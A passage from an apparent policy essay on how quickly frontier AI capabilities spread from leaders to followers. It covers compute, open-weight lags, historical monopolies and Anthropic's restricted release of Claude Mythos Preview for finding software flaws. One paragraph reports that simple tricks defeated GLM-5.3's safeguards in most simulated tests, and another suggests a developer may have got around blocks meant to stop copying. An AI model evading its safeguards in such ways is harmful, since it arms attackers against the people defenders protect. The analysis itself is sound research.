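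The amount of computation used in training is consistent with copying, though it doesn't prove it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, whose score it nearly matched less than six months later. Better algorithms would explain little of that difference, since at the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, they would have cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. Moonshot may have had better methods of its own, and Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. But if copying accounts for much of the difference, followers depend on the leader to give them access to its models, and the lag might lengthen when a leader decides to keep its best model to itself.

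GLM-5.3 is some evidence against that worry. Z.ai built a model that could write complete attacks even though the leading companies were trying to block such answers. Z.ai either did not need to copy those answers or found a way around the blocks.

Being allowed to download a model is also different from being able to run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would take nineteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips to hold, and almost nobody has that at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a good home graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so a person who wants to depend on nobody else may have to wait considerably longer than the headline lag.

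Most users can rent a large open-weight model from a hosting company instead, often cheaply. At the developers' list prices, AISI's long hacking test cost about $85 per run with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these. Users who dislike one host can move to another that runs the same model, which protects them against any single supplier, but all the hosts still need chips.

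### Computing power

Chips have spread much less than models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies control about two-thirds of cloud computing, which includes much besides AI.

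China's new construction may not close the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips and cost Huawei an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch expects the site to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. If the new computing power installed worldwide each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would roughly triple over the same period.

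Huawei cannot easily make up the difference by producing more chips, because it lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Taken together, these estimates imply that Nvidia's total computing power would go from about 200 times Huawei's to about 100 times.

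Followers do better than these figures suggest. China has about a seventh of the American computing power. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, where the leader's effective computation grows fourteenfold a year, a developer with a seventh as much would be about nine months behind. Epoch's general estimate of the lag is less than half that, and its stricter estimate is also under nine months. Copying may be part of the reason. Another reason is that training one model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, so a national total doesn't show how much computing power a single developer can use.

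Running models is different, because each copy takes up chips for as long as it works. A follower with a model as good as the leader's but a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, and so has about a tenth of the AI workforce for research, hacking or defence. Cotra worried about a company with exclusive use of an enormous AI workforce. Publishing the weights of an equally good model would end the exclusivity, but the leader's workforce would still be about ten times the size of the follower's. Supporters of diffusion who cite lags of a few months are measuring model quality and leaving out how many copies each side can run.

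### Usage and revenue

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, reports that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue in the small part of the market it covers. Writers on AI and competition often cite these figures for closed models in general. Brookings repeated both in January 2026 as evidence that closed developers lock in their customers.

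Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a website where customers can send requests to any of hundreds of models. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the world's spending on running AI models. From May to September 2025, its customers bought about four closed-model tokens for every open-model token, but spent 24 times as much on closed models. Closed models therefore cost about six times as much per token. Nagle gives the same figure in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

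OpenRouter's customers can change models almost at once, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that the site attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. Closed models' share of the whole market in 2025 was therefore probably above 80%. The study also suggests that the technical difficulty of switching was not the main obstacle to using open models on this site, since customers could switch easily and mostly didn't. Many may have thought the closed models were better for their work, or trusted the companies behind them more.

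The usage figure is also out of date. By June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be traced to either an open-weight or a closed model, according to the investor Tunguz. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would have earned about 73% of the revenue from 31% of the usage. Cloutier and colleagues help explain the change. They say hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

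That is encouraging for people who rely on being able to switch providers. Customers who could leave easily did so once the alternative was good enough, and it took about a year. But OpenRouter's data doesn't include large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those companies have more to rebuild if they switch. Also, a leader that loses most of the routine work but keeps most of the revenue can still outspend its rivals on the next model.

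### Is access to the frontier narrowing?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that the newest capabilities might become harder to get even if old ones spread quickly. He published it in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. He expected three trends to reinforce one another.

Developers will hold back models that could help attackers, to give defenders a head start. They will also restrict access to stop distillation, since a company cannot easily earn back its research costs if rivals copy each model within six months.

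Leicht's second reason is computing power. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served somebody else. Like Toner, he agrees that any given capability quickly gets cheaper, but he expects the successor to Mythos to cost more than Mythos did. People competing with each other or defending themselves against attackers need the best model available, so cheaper versions of last year's do not help them much.

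Finally, Leicht expects the US government to get involved, at first for security reasons and later to gain leverage over other countries. A new model might go first to the national security agencies, then to trusted American firms, then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months later, often through limited products and without enough computing power to use it fully. By then the next model would be going through the same stages.

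The lags measured since May don't support the claim that restrictions would hold followers back. In July, AISI estimated the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then took about four and a half months to catch up. But Leicht's main claim is about the months before followers catch up. He agrees that everyone eventually gets the capability, so a stable lag is compatible with his prediction. A better test of his claim is how long leaders keep new models from ordinary customers.

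By that test, his forecast has so far been too pessimistic about general access. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, 2026, and released it to the public on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart. Partners got access first, as Leicht described, but the public waited only thirteen days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it immediately set a new record on Epoch's index, so the public could use the best model Epoch had scored.

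He was closer to the truth about hacking. The models that leading developers sell to the public refuse much of what the developers' own staff can do with them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against the protected Claude models. So an ordinary customer who buys the leading model doesn't get all of its abilities, and the missing part matters most in a contest between attackers and defenders.

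Computing power has not become obviously scarcer for ordinary buyers. In August, Cloutier and colleagues described developers competing hard for customers. They also noted that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March. This is good evidence that people could get plenty of capable AI, but it doesn't settle Leicht's point about the best models, whose price could rise while other models get cheaper.

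Government involvement has been milder than he feared. The White House has set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, and it reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If such reviews began to delay releases, they would distort the measurements. If a review held up a closed model for two months while an open-weight rival kept its schedule, the measured lag would be two months shorter, even though the rival had not moved any faster and the developer and its reviewers could use the closed model all along.

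## Historical cases of concentrated technology

Measurements of AI leads go back only to 2023, which is too recent to show how powerful leads usually end. Older technologies have longer records. For each one, we can ask what a few actors held, how long they held it, what ended their lead, what harm they did in the meantime, and where the comparison with AI fails.

| Case | What a few actors held | How long | What ended or limited it |
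|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The only atomic bombs | Four years, 1945 to 1949 | A Soviet bomb |
| Encryption | Strong ciphers, and with them the power to read other people's messages | About fifty years, to 2000 | Free software, foreign competition, courts and Congress |
| Railways | The only transport out of many farming districts | Over twenty years before the first federal law, in 1887 | The law limited their power but did not end it |
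| Standard Oil | Pipelines and railway contracts for moving oil | About thirty years, to 1911 | A court-ordered break-up |
| The Bell System | Telephone lines, equipment and patents | At least 35 years, to 1984 | Free patent licences in 1956 and a break-up in 1984 |

### Nuclear weapons

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American government's senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up with the atomic bomb project within four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, which surprised most American military planners (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

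The worst harm came at the beginning, when American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a month of the first test. Some of the project's scientists had warned the government about the weapon, but the public learned of it only when the government used it. This supports the claim that even a short lead can cause serious harm, especially if outsiders don't know about it.

The Americans gained less from the rest of their nuclear monopoly than they had hoped. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but sole possession of the bomb did not give him control over what other governments did. He turned to cooperation when he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations.

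In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that the United States give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread those plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The plan used diffusion as a backup in case accountability failed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment to enforce its rules.

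Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it harsher by demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. The sanction brought the proposal closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. But each government proposed a system in which the other would be held accountable first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey as a first step, while the United States kept its bombs until late in the process and could walk away with little to lose. The Soviet counterproposal would have destroyed all bombs within three months, left punishment to each country's own laws and kept the veto.

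Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would probably have been enough to make the talks fail. By mid-1946, the United States had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the veto mattered less than both sides supposed, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

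So the American nuclear monopoly ended through diffusion. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Meanwhile, the early leaders kept advancing. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union did, and the two countries' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. They didn't reach their first agreements on strategic arms until 1972, a quarter of a century after Baruch's speech.

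The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 created something like a forum. Countries without the bomb promise not to acquire it and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council. But the treaty lets the five countries that had tested a weapon by then keep theirs. Those five promised to negotiate about disarmament, but each has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can veto any penalty against itself. Inspectors therefore mainly hold to account the countries without the weapon, while diffusion has increased the number of countries that have it and answer to nobody from one to several.

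Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a supporter of diffusion could argue from this that the balance worked anyway. Fear of retaliation surely contributed. It protected the nuclear powers from one another but gave much less protection to countries that had neither a bomb nor an ally with one. It also depended on every leader in every crisis judging the danger correctly.

Nuclear technology differs from AI in several ways that weaken the comparison. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead in AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that inspection worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and that it still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but people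 can copy a finished model without making any chips.

Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that affects how long a lead lasts. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can be safe even from a rival with far more weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful against a rival.

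### Encryption

For decades after the Second World War, armies and governments were almost the only customers for serious encryption. Banisar writes in *Stopping Science* that American officials wanted to keep it that way to preserve their ability to monitor communications anywhere in the world. In the 1970s, engineers at IBM and several academics made strong encryption public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to gain legal control over research, so the government turned to export rules.

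Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how those rules worked. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, the method that secures internet commerce, so he is not a neutral source, but much of the account rests on public events. The law classed encryption with munitions, and each sale abroad needed a licence naming the final customer. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of every product. Many therefore sold the weak export version to everyone, which left Americans with poor security too.

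In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer could find such a key in about a month.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Giacomello suggests its release on June 5, 1991 as a starting date for what people later called the cryptowars. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for over a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect the decision had something to do with a book in which MIT Press had printed the program's complete source code in a typeface that scanners could read. The government did not want to argue that a book fell outside the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

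The government kept looking for a compromise. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a stronger standard with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but hardly anyone bought it. In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, many of whose members had worked in government, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. That September, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would relax the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the new policy allowed keys of any length, with some exceptions, and did not require a way for officials to recover them. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000.

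Encryption is the strongest of these cases for letting a capability spread. Online banking and shopping came to depend on it. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before September 11, 2001, and when a senator called for new controls a few weeks after the attacks, he got no support and soon gave up. Criminals also use strong encryption, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. But export rules seem very unlikely to have stopped them, and the rules had made everyone else more vulnerable to theft.

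But diffusion was slow. Diffie and Landau themselves say the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The controls failed once the internet had created a large demand for security and volunteers around the world were writing software that no company could be told to withdraw. European governments also stopped cooperating after they learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network.

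The government that loosened its control of encryption was also accountable. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish his encryption code and won in two courts. The government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could rehear the case, then persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide, which spared it a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. Officials changed their conduct because they expected a judgement, as Bovens says they should. Gore also wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. A company that keeps its best model to itself faces no such lawsuit, because the First Amendment restrains the government and gives nobody a right to a company's software.

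Encryption differs from AI most in how much it favours the defender. If a cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as much work to break as a 40-bit key, but is almost no harder to use. Twenty extra bits cancel a millionfold advantage in computing power. A citizen with an ordinary computer could therefore keep a secret from even the best-funded intelligence agency.

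Few other contests favour the defender as strongly as encryption does. A hospital defending its network cannot make an attacker's job a million times harder by changing a setting, and an attacker with more computing power can search for more flaws. The spread of AI would give people similar protection only in fields where a modest defence can defeat a much stronger attack. Finding and fixing flaws before software is sold may be one such field, though the hospital still has to install the fixed version.

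### Railways and Standard Oil

In the years after the American Civil War, private companies owned the railways and nobody regulated them, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The companies competed on long routes between cities, but many small places had only one line, and farmers there could not build their own. A merchant in a big city could switch railways, but these farmers had to pay what the company charged or let their grain rot. Companies gave discounts to large shippers and charged high prices where customers had no alternative, which was hardest on farmers with small loads.

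Farmers' organisations won control of several state legislatures in the 1870s and passed laws against these practices. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877, but the state commissions were ineffective, incompetent and in some cases corrupt. In 1886 the Court struck down an Illinois law, ruling that only Congress could regulate trade between states. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year, 22 years after the war ended.

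The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal body that could require companies across a whole industry to explain their conduct. On paper, the Commission met all of Bovens's criteria for an accountability forum. Its five members could not own railway shares, and they could summon witnesses and demand a company's books and contracts. Railways had to publish their prices and give ten days' notice before raising them. A manager who deliberately broke the law could be fined up to $5,000, and a customer could sue for damages.

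The National Archives says the law was not very effective in practice. Some provisions encouraged competition while others punished it, and it was technically and politically difficult to work out which prices were discriminatory. The more successful parts were the duty to submit annual reports and the ban on special rates.

Those special rates connect the railways with Standard Oil. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) explains that the company gained its dominance in the 1870s and 1880s by controlling how oil moved, through its own pipelines and through contracts with railways that shut rivals out. A refiner with better methods was no threat if he couldn't get his oil to market. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, but it took another 21 years for anyone to use it successfully against Standard Oil. The company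 lost its final appeal in 1911 and had to split into 34 companies.

Rivals had lost business for decades by then, and the monopoly may also have held back inventions, a loss that was harder to see because the inventions didn't yet exist. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in oil-related fields with patents in neighbouring fields. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the break-up, and afterwards the oil-related fields produced about 15% more patents, with a plausible range from 5% to 25%. If the break-up caused that increase, the monopoly had been holding back invention.

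Railway regulation took twenty-two years, long enough for forty-four successive six-month leads in AI. If AI oversight took as long, the models that prompted it would be obsolete by the time it began. The railway delay is the best historical evidence for building a forum before anybody needs it.

Late accountability still partly worked, because neither the railways nor Standard Oil could use the delay to escape the law. They could bribe and lobby, but they could not replace the army or make the courts depend on them for advice. Most of the harm was also financial, and a court can order a company to repay money. If the same is true of AI companies, slow regulation will be expensive but not disastrous. Cotra worries that it might not be true of a company whose systems outclass every other defence.

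### The Bell System

The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned local telephone companies, long-distance lines, the equipment maker Western Electric and Bell Labs, the research laboratory that invented the transistor. Together they formed the Bell System. The local companies bought equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor with a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the Bell System.

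The lawsuit's first effects came well before any verdict. In 1952 AT&T began to license its transistor patents to any company for $25,000, which counted towards future royalties. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) report in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that managers avoided charging a lot because they did not want to draw attention to the company's market power during the lawsuit. Another reason was that Bell's engineers hoped to learn from what others did with the device. AT&T also held a nine-day course for people from nearly forty companies, and over thirty companies bought licences. Sony, then a small, struggling Japanese firm, used its licence to make pocket radios.

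Nagler and colleagues found a jump in patents that built on the transistor after 1952, but no further jump when AT&T later cut its royalties. Being allowed to use the invention and learning how to make it seem to have mattered more than the royalty rate. Something similar may hold for AI, where a company that publishes a model's weights usually keeps much of what it knows about training to itself.

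The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to all but a few large companies that already had agreements with it, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The licensing requirement opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those then in force in the United States.

To estimate the effect, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. From 1949 to 1954, the two groups were cited at similar rates. From 1955, the year after AT&T offered to settle by licensing all its patents for reasonable royalties, the Bell patents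 were cited more often than the others. The difference lasted until 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

Over those years, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have otherwise. Most of the increase came from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Companies that already had licences did not start citing Bell more, which makes it less likely that the increase came from growing interest in Bell's fields. A citation is only a rough sign that one invention builds on another, but the timing and the comparison group make this unusually good evidence that a sanction caused a technology to spread.

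Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation increased almost everywhere except in telecommunications equipment, where the government had intended it to. Anyone could now make a telephone from Bell's designs, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others. Free access to an invention helped people who could sell what they made with it. Open-weight models may have the same limit. A start-up can download one for free and still fail if a rival controls the cloud service, phone or office software through which customers would use its product.

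The decree was also weaker than the government had wanted, and AT&T did much to weaken it. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, and its secretary warned that breaking up the company would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury, and the decree largely followed the company's list. A House committee later judged the decree worthless as a remedy for monopoly, and its benefits to the rest of the economy were mostly accidental.

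The government sued AT&T again in 1974 over much the same conduct. The Defense Department objected again, but this time William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to settle without a real separation. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which were then free to buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

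Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that patenting in the affected fields rose by 19% after Bell's break-up, with a plausible range from 7% to 31%. Other companies produced far more new patents than Bell lost, and they explored a wider range of ideas. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its output of important inventions did not fall, even though many people had feared that a break-up would ruin the best industrial laboratory in the world.

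Foreign companies gained too. In 1978 the United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment, but by 1988 it had a $2.6 billion deficit, as Watzinger and Schnitzer note. A government that worries about Chinese AI might find such a shift unacceptable, even if consumers were better off.

Like a modern AI company, Bell was strong in research and the government depended on it. But regulators set its prices to allow a fixed return on its investments, and the decree kept it out of other industries, so it lost little when others used its patents there. An AI company that had to give away its models might cut its research much more. Bell's local lines were also a bottleneck that a court could identify and detach. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether today's technology companies have anything comparable. In AI, data centres are a plausible candidate, but separating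 them from the developers would not make anyone examine what the models do.

### The internet's open protocols

The internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, never had a monopoly owner, so they can't show how a monopoly ends or what harm it does before then. People dispute whether the internet's openness came naturally. If it did, AI may also open up without help. Konwinski says it took deliberate choices, but he is arguing for a publicly funded alternative to the big AI companies, which gives him a reason to say so.

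The telephone network independently supports his view. It is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it was a communications network in the same country and partly in the same decades, and its owner, Bell, kept it closed for as long as the government allowed. Owners of profitable networks don't usually open them unless forced to, and outsiders got access to Bell's through orders and lawsuits. In 1971, for example, regulators made Bell connect its network to MCI, a new long-distance company that sent calls between microwave towers.

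The internet and the web, by contrast, came from publicly funded institutions that could afford to give their work away. The US Defense Department paid for the research network that became the internet and had no telephone business to protect. CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, gave up its rights to the original software in 1993. Openness was a choice, but an easy one for these institutions. It would be far harder for a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model and has investors to repay.

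An open protocol also becomes more useful to its first users as others adopt it, because they have more people to talk to, whereas a company that uses a powerful model to outperform its rivals loses part of its advantage when they get the model too. Yet open protocols did not prevent concentration in the services built on them. Anyone can still start a website without permission, but a handful of companies came to dominate search, social networks and cloud computing.

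### Choosing the cases

Anyone who picks five or six historical cases can choose ones that support their view. Someone who wants AI to spread can cite encryption, while someone who wants it controlled can cite the atomic bomb. Even a single case can be used by both sides. Nagler and colleagues mention James Watt's steam engine patent, which some historians blame for delaying better engines for years and others defend. People also tend to choose famous technologies, which leaves out dangerous inventions that stayed secret and technological leads that faded before anyone noticed them.

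Even careful research has few cases to draw on. Watzinger and Schnitzer count only one break-up of a monopolist under the relevant part of the Sherman Act in the past hundred years, and acknowledge that there are too few to test whether the rise in patents after both break-ups was a coincidence. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend focusing less on the outcome than on how people made decisions, such as why Byrnes changed his mind or why each side wanted the other to disarm first.

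None of the five holders in the table made its lead permanent, but five cases are too few to show that lock-in is unlikely. Even if they were a random sample, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a true chance of lock-in as high as 45%. In the calculation with invented numbers, building checks early was worthwhile if the chance of lock-in was above 0.4%, and ruling out a chance that small would take about 750 cases without a lock-in. The sample also could not have included a permanent worldwide lock-in, because we would still be living under it.

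The cases also involve different kinds of technology. A bomb is a weapon, so every new owner adds to the danger, even if owners deter one another. Railways and telephone lines are networks whose owners have power because customers have no alternative, and requiring them to serve everyone can do a lot of good. AI is a general technology that people can use as a weapon, for security or to build businesses that depend on it, so a lesson from one case may apply to one use of a model but not another.

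The transistor is probably the closest match to AI. It was used in hearing aids and in the bombing systems of military aircraft, and AT&T's first meeting about the technology, in 1951, was for people working on military equipment. Licensing it widely did not require anyone to decide in advance which uses were safe. But anyone who bought transistors to build a weapon still needed skilled engineers to design it, whereas an AI model can do part of the engineers' work.

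## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had picked, whereas AT&T had let any company license the transistor for a fee. The model could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. The events that followed are the closest thing so far to a test of diffusion and accountability on AI itself, because Anthropic alone had a dangerous capability for a time and then others caught up.

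### Who got the model

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself, in *Project Glasswing*. The others included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

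Most of these choices are easy to defend, since a flaw in Windows or Linux endangers many millions of people. But Anthropic also had something to gain from some of its partners. It had recently made deals for computing capacity with three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Security firms with Mythos Preview also had an advantage over competitors without it.

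OpenAI also limited access to its strongest hacking models, but it gave more people access. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes a tiered scheme that let qualified defenders use a special version called GPT-5.4-Cyber. In June, OpenAI announced the full version of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). It also started a programme for maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers. Security engineers in the programme review what the models find and help with the repairs (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026).

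Anthropic's lead was only about a month over OpenAI and about five months over Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 came out less than four months later. One open-weight model doesn't mean that many companies have such models, but it is enough for an attacker.

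### Time to prepare

In 2025 Toner had proposed that society use such a lead to prepare. She calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its general availability an adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting which capabilities are coming, so that preparations start earlier. Many of these preparations don't require AI, such as planning how to restore services after an attack, or stockpiling masks and checking who orders synthetic DNA to protect against engineered diseases.

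A buffer works only if it lasts longer than the preparations take, defenders have access to the tools they need, and they use the time. For software, the preparations include finding a flaw, confirming it, reporting it, writing a repair and getting everyone to install it. Suppose the buffer lasts 150 days. If someone reports a flaw on the first day and the maintainers repair it in two weeks, users have over four months to install the new version. If someone finds a flaw on day 100 and the report waits 30 days in a queue, the same two-week repair leaves users six days.

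Toner acknowledges that a buffer may not be enough. Infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul in time, or a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about a world where several dangerous capabilities arrive at once.

Ee and Kraprayoon worry more about complacency. They compare restricted access to China's early success against Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than some foreign ones and too few old people had taken them. When China lifted its restrictions, many people died.

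### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, but the update does not give the total number of flaws the partners fixed.

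The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and this is how far the serious flaws had got:

| Stage reached by May 22 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview judged them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed that they were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
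| Maintainers had repaired them | 75 |

(Some of the 530 skipped the checks because maintainers had asked for reports at once.)

If the unchecked flaws were real and serious as often as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 such flaws. Maintainers would have had to fix about 180 a week to repair them all before a comparable open-weight model arrived. In the first six and a half weeks, they fixed at most about 12 a week. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and also found few confirmed repairs, 97 for 1,596 reported flaws.

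Those rates probably understate what maintainers eventually achieved. By convention they have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were recent. Some projects also repair flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic accepted that slow repair was a problem, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses did much better with their own code, repairing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model. They could pay people to do the work and didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to accept it.

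The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been repaired, that something about the data looked odd and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since a public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but without those details outsiders couldn't judge how well the scheme was working.

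Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations that used the model rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Epoch AI warns that the rise might be due to the amount of money spent on searching. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a data-transfer program that people had already searched very thoroughly with other AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

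Epoch AI separates finding flaws from building attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It was also very good at finding flaws, but earlier models had been good at that too. If that is right, the money and staff that came with Glasswing may have mattered as much as exclusive access to the model, and an excluded hospital with a bigger budget could have started work with a model already on sale.

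Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first partners were mostly large American companies. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities, they note, spend too little on security and cannot compete with banks for staff. Many of these organisations have got by so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but that may change if AI makes attacks cheap. Security companies have little reason to design products for such small, varied customers. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who needs help most, pay for tools that fit a water utility's equipment and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending over $40 million on repair tools for hospitals.

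Anthropic added organisations from power, water and healthcare on June 2, eight weeks after the launch, bringing the total to about 200 partners. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Comparing these numbers somewhat understates the programme's reach, because one fix by Microsoft protects every customer who installs it. But hospitals also run old equipment and custom software that Microsoft cannot fix.

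### Restriction or resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they think the main effort should go into resilience because restriction can gain only a few months.

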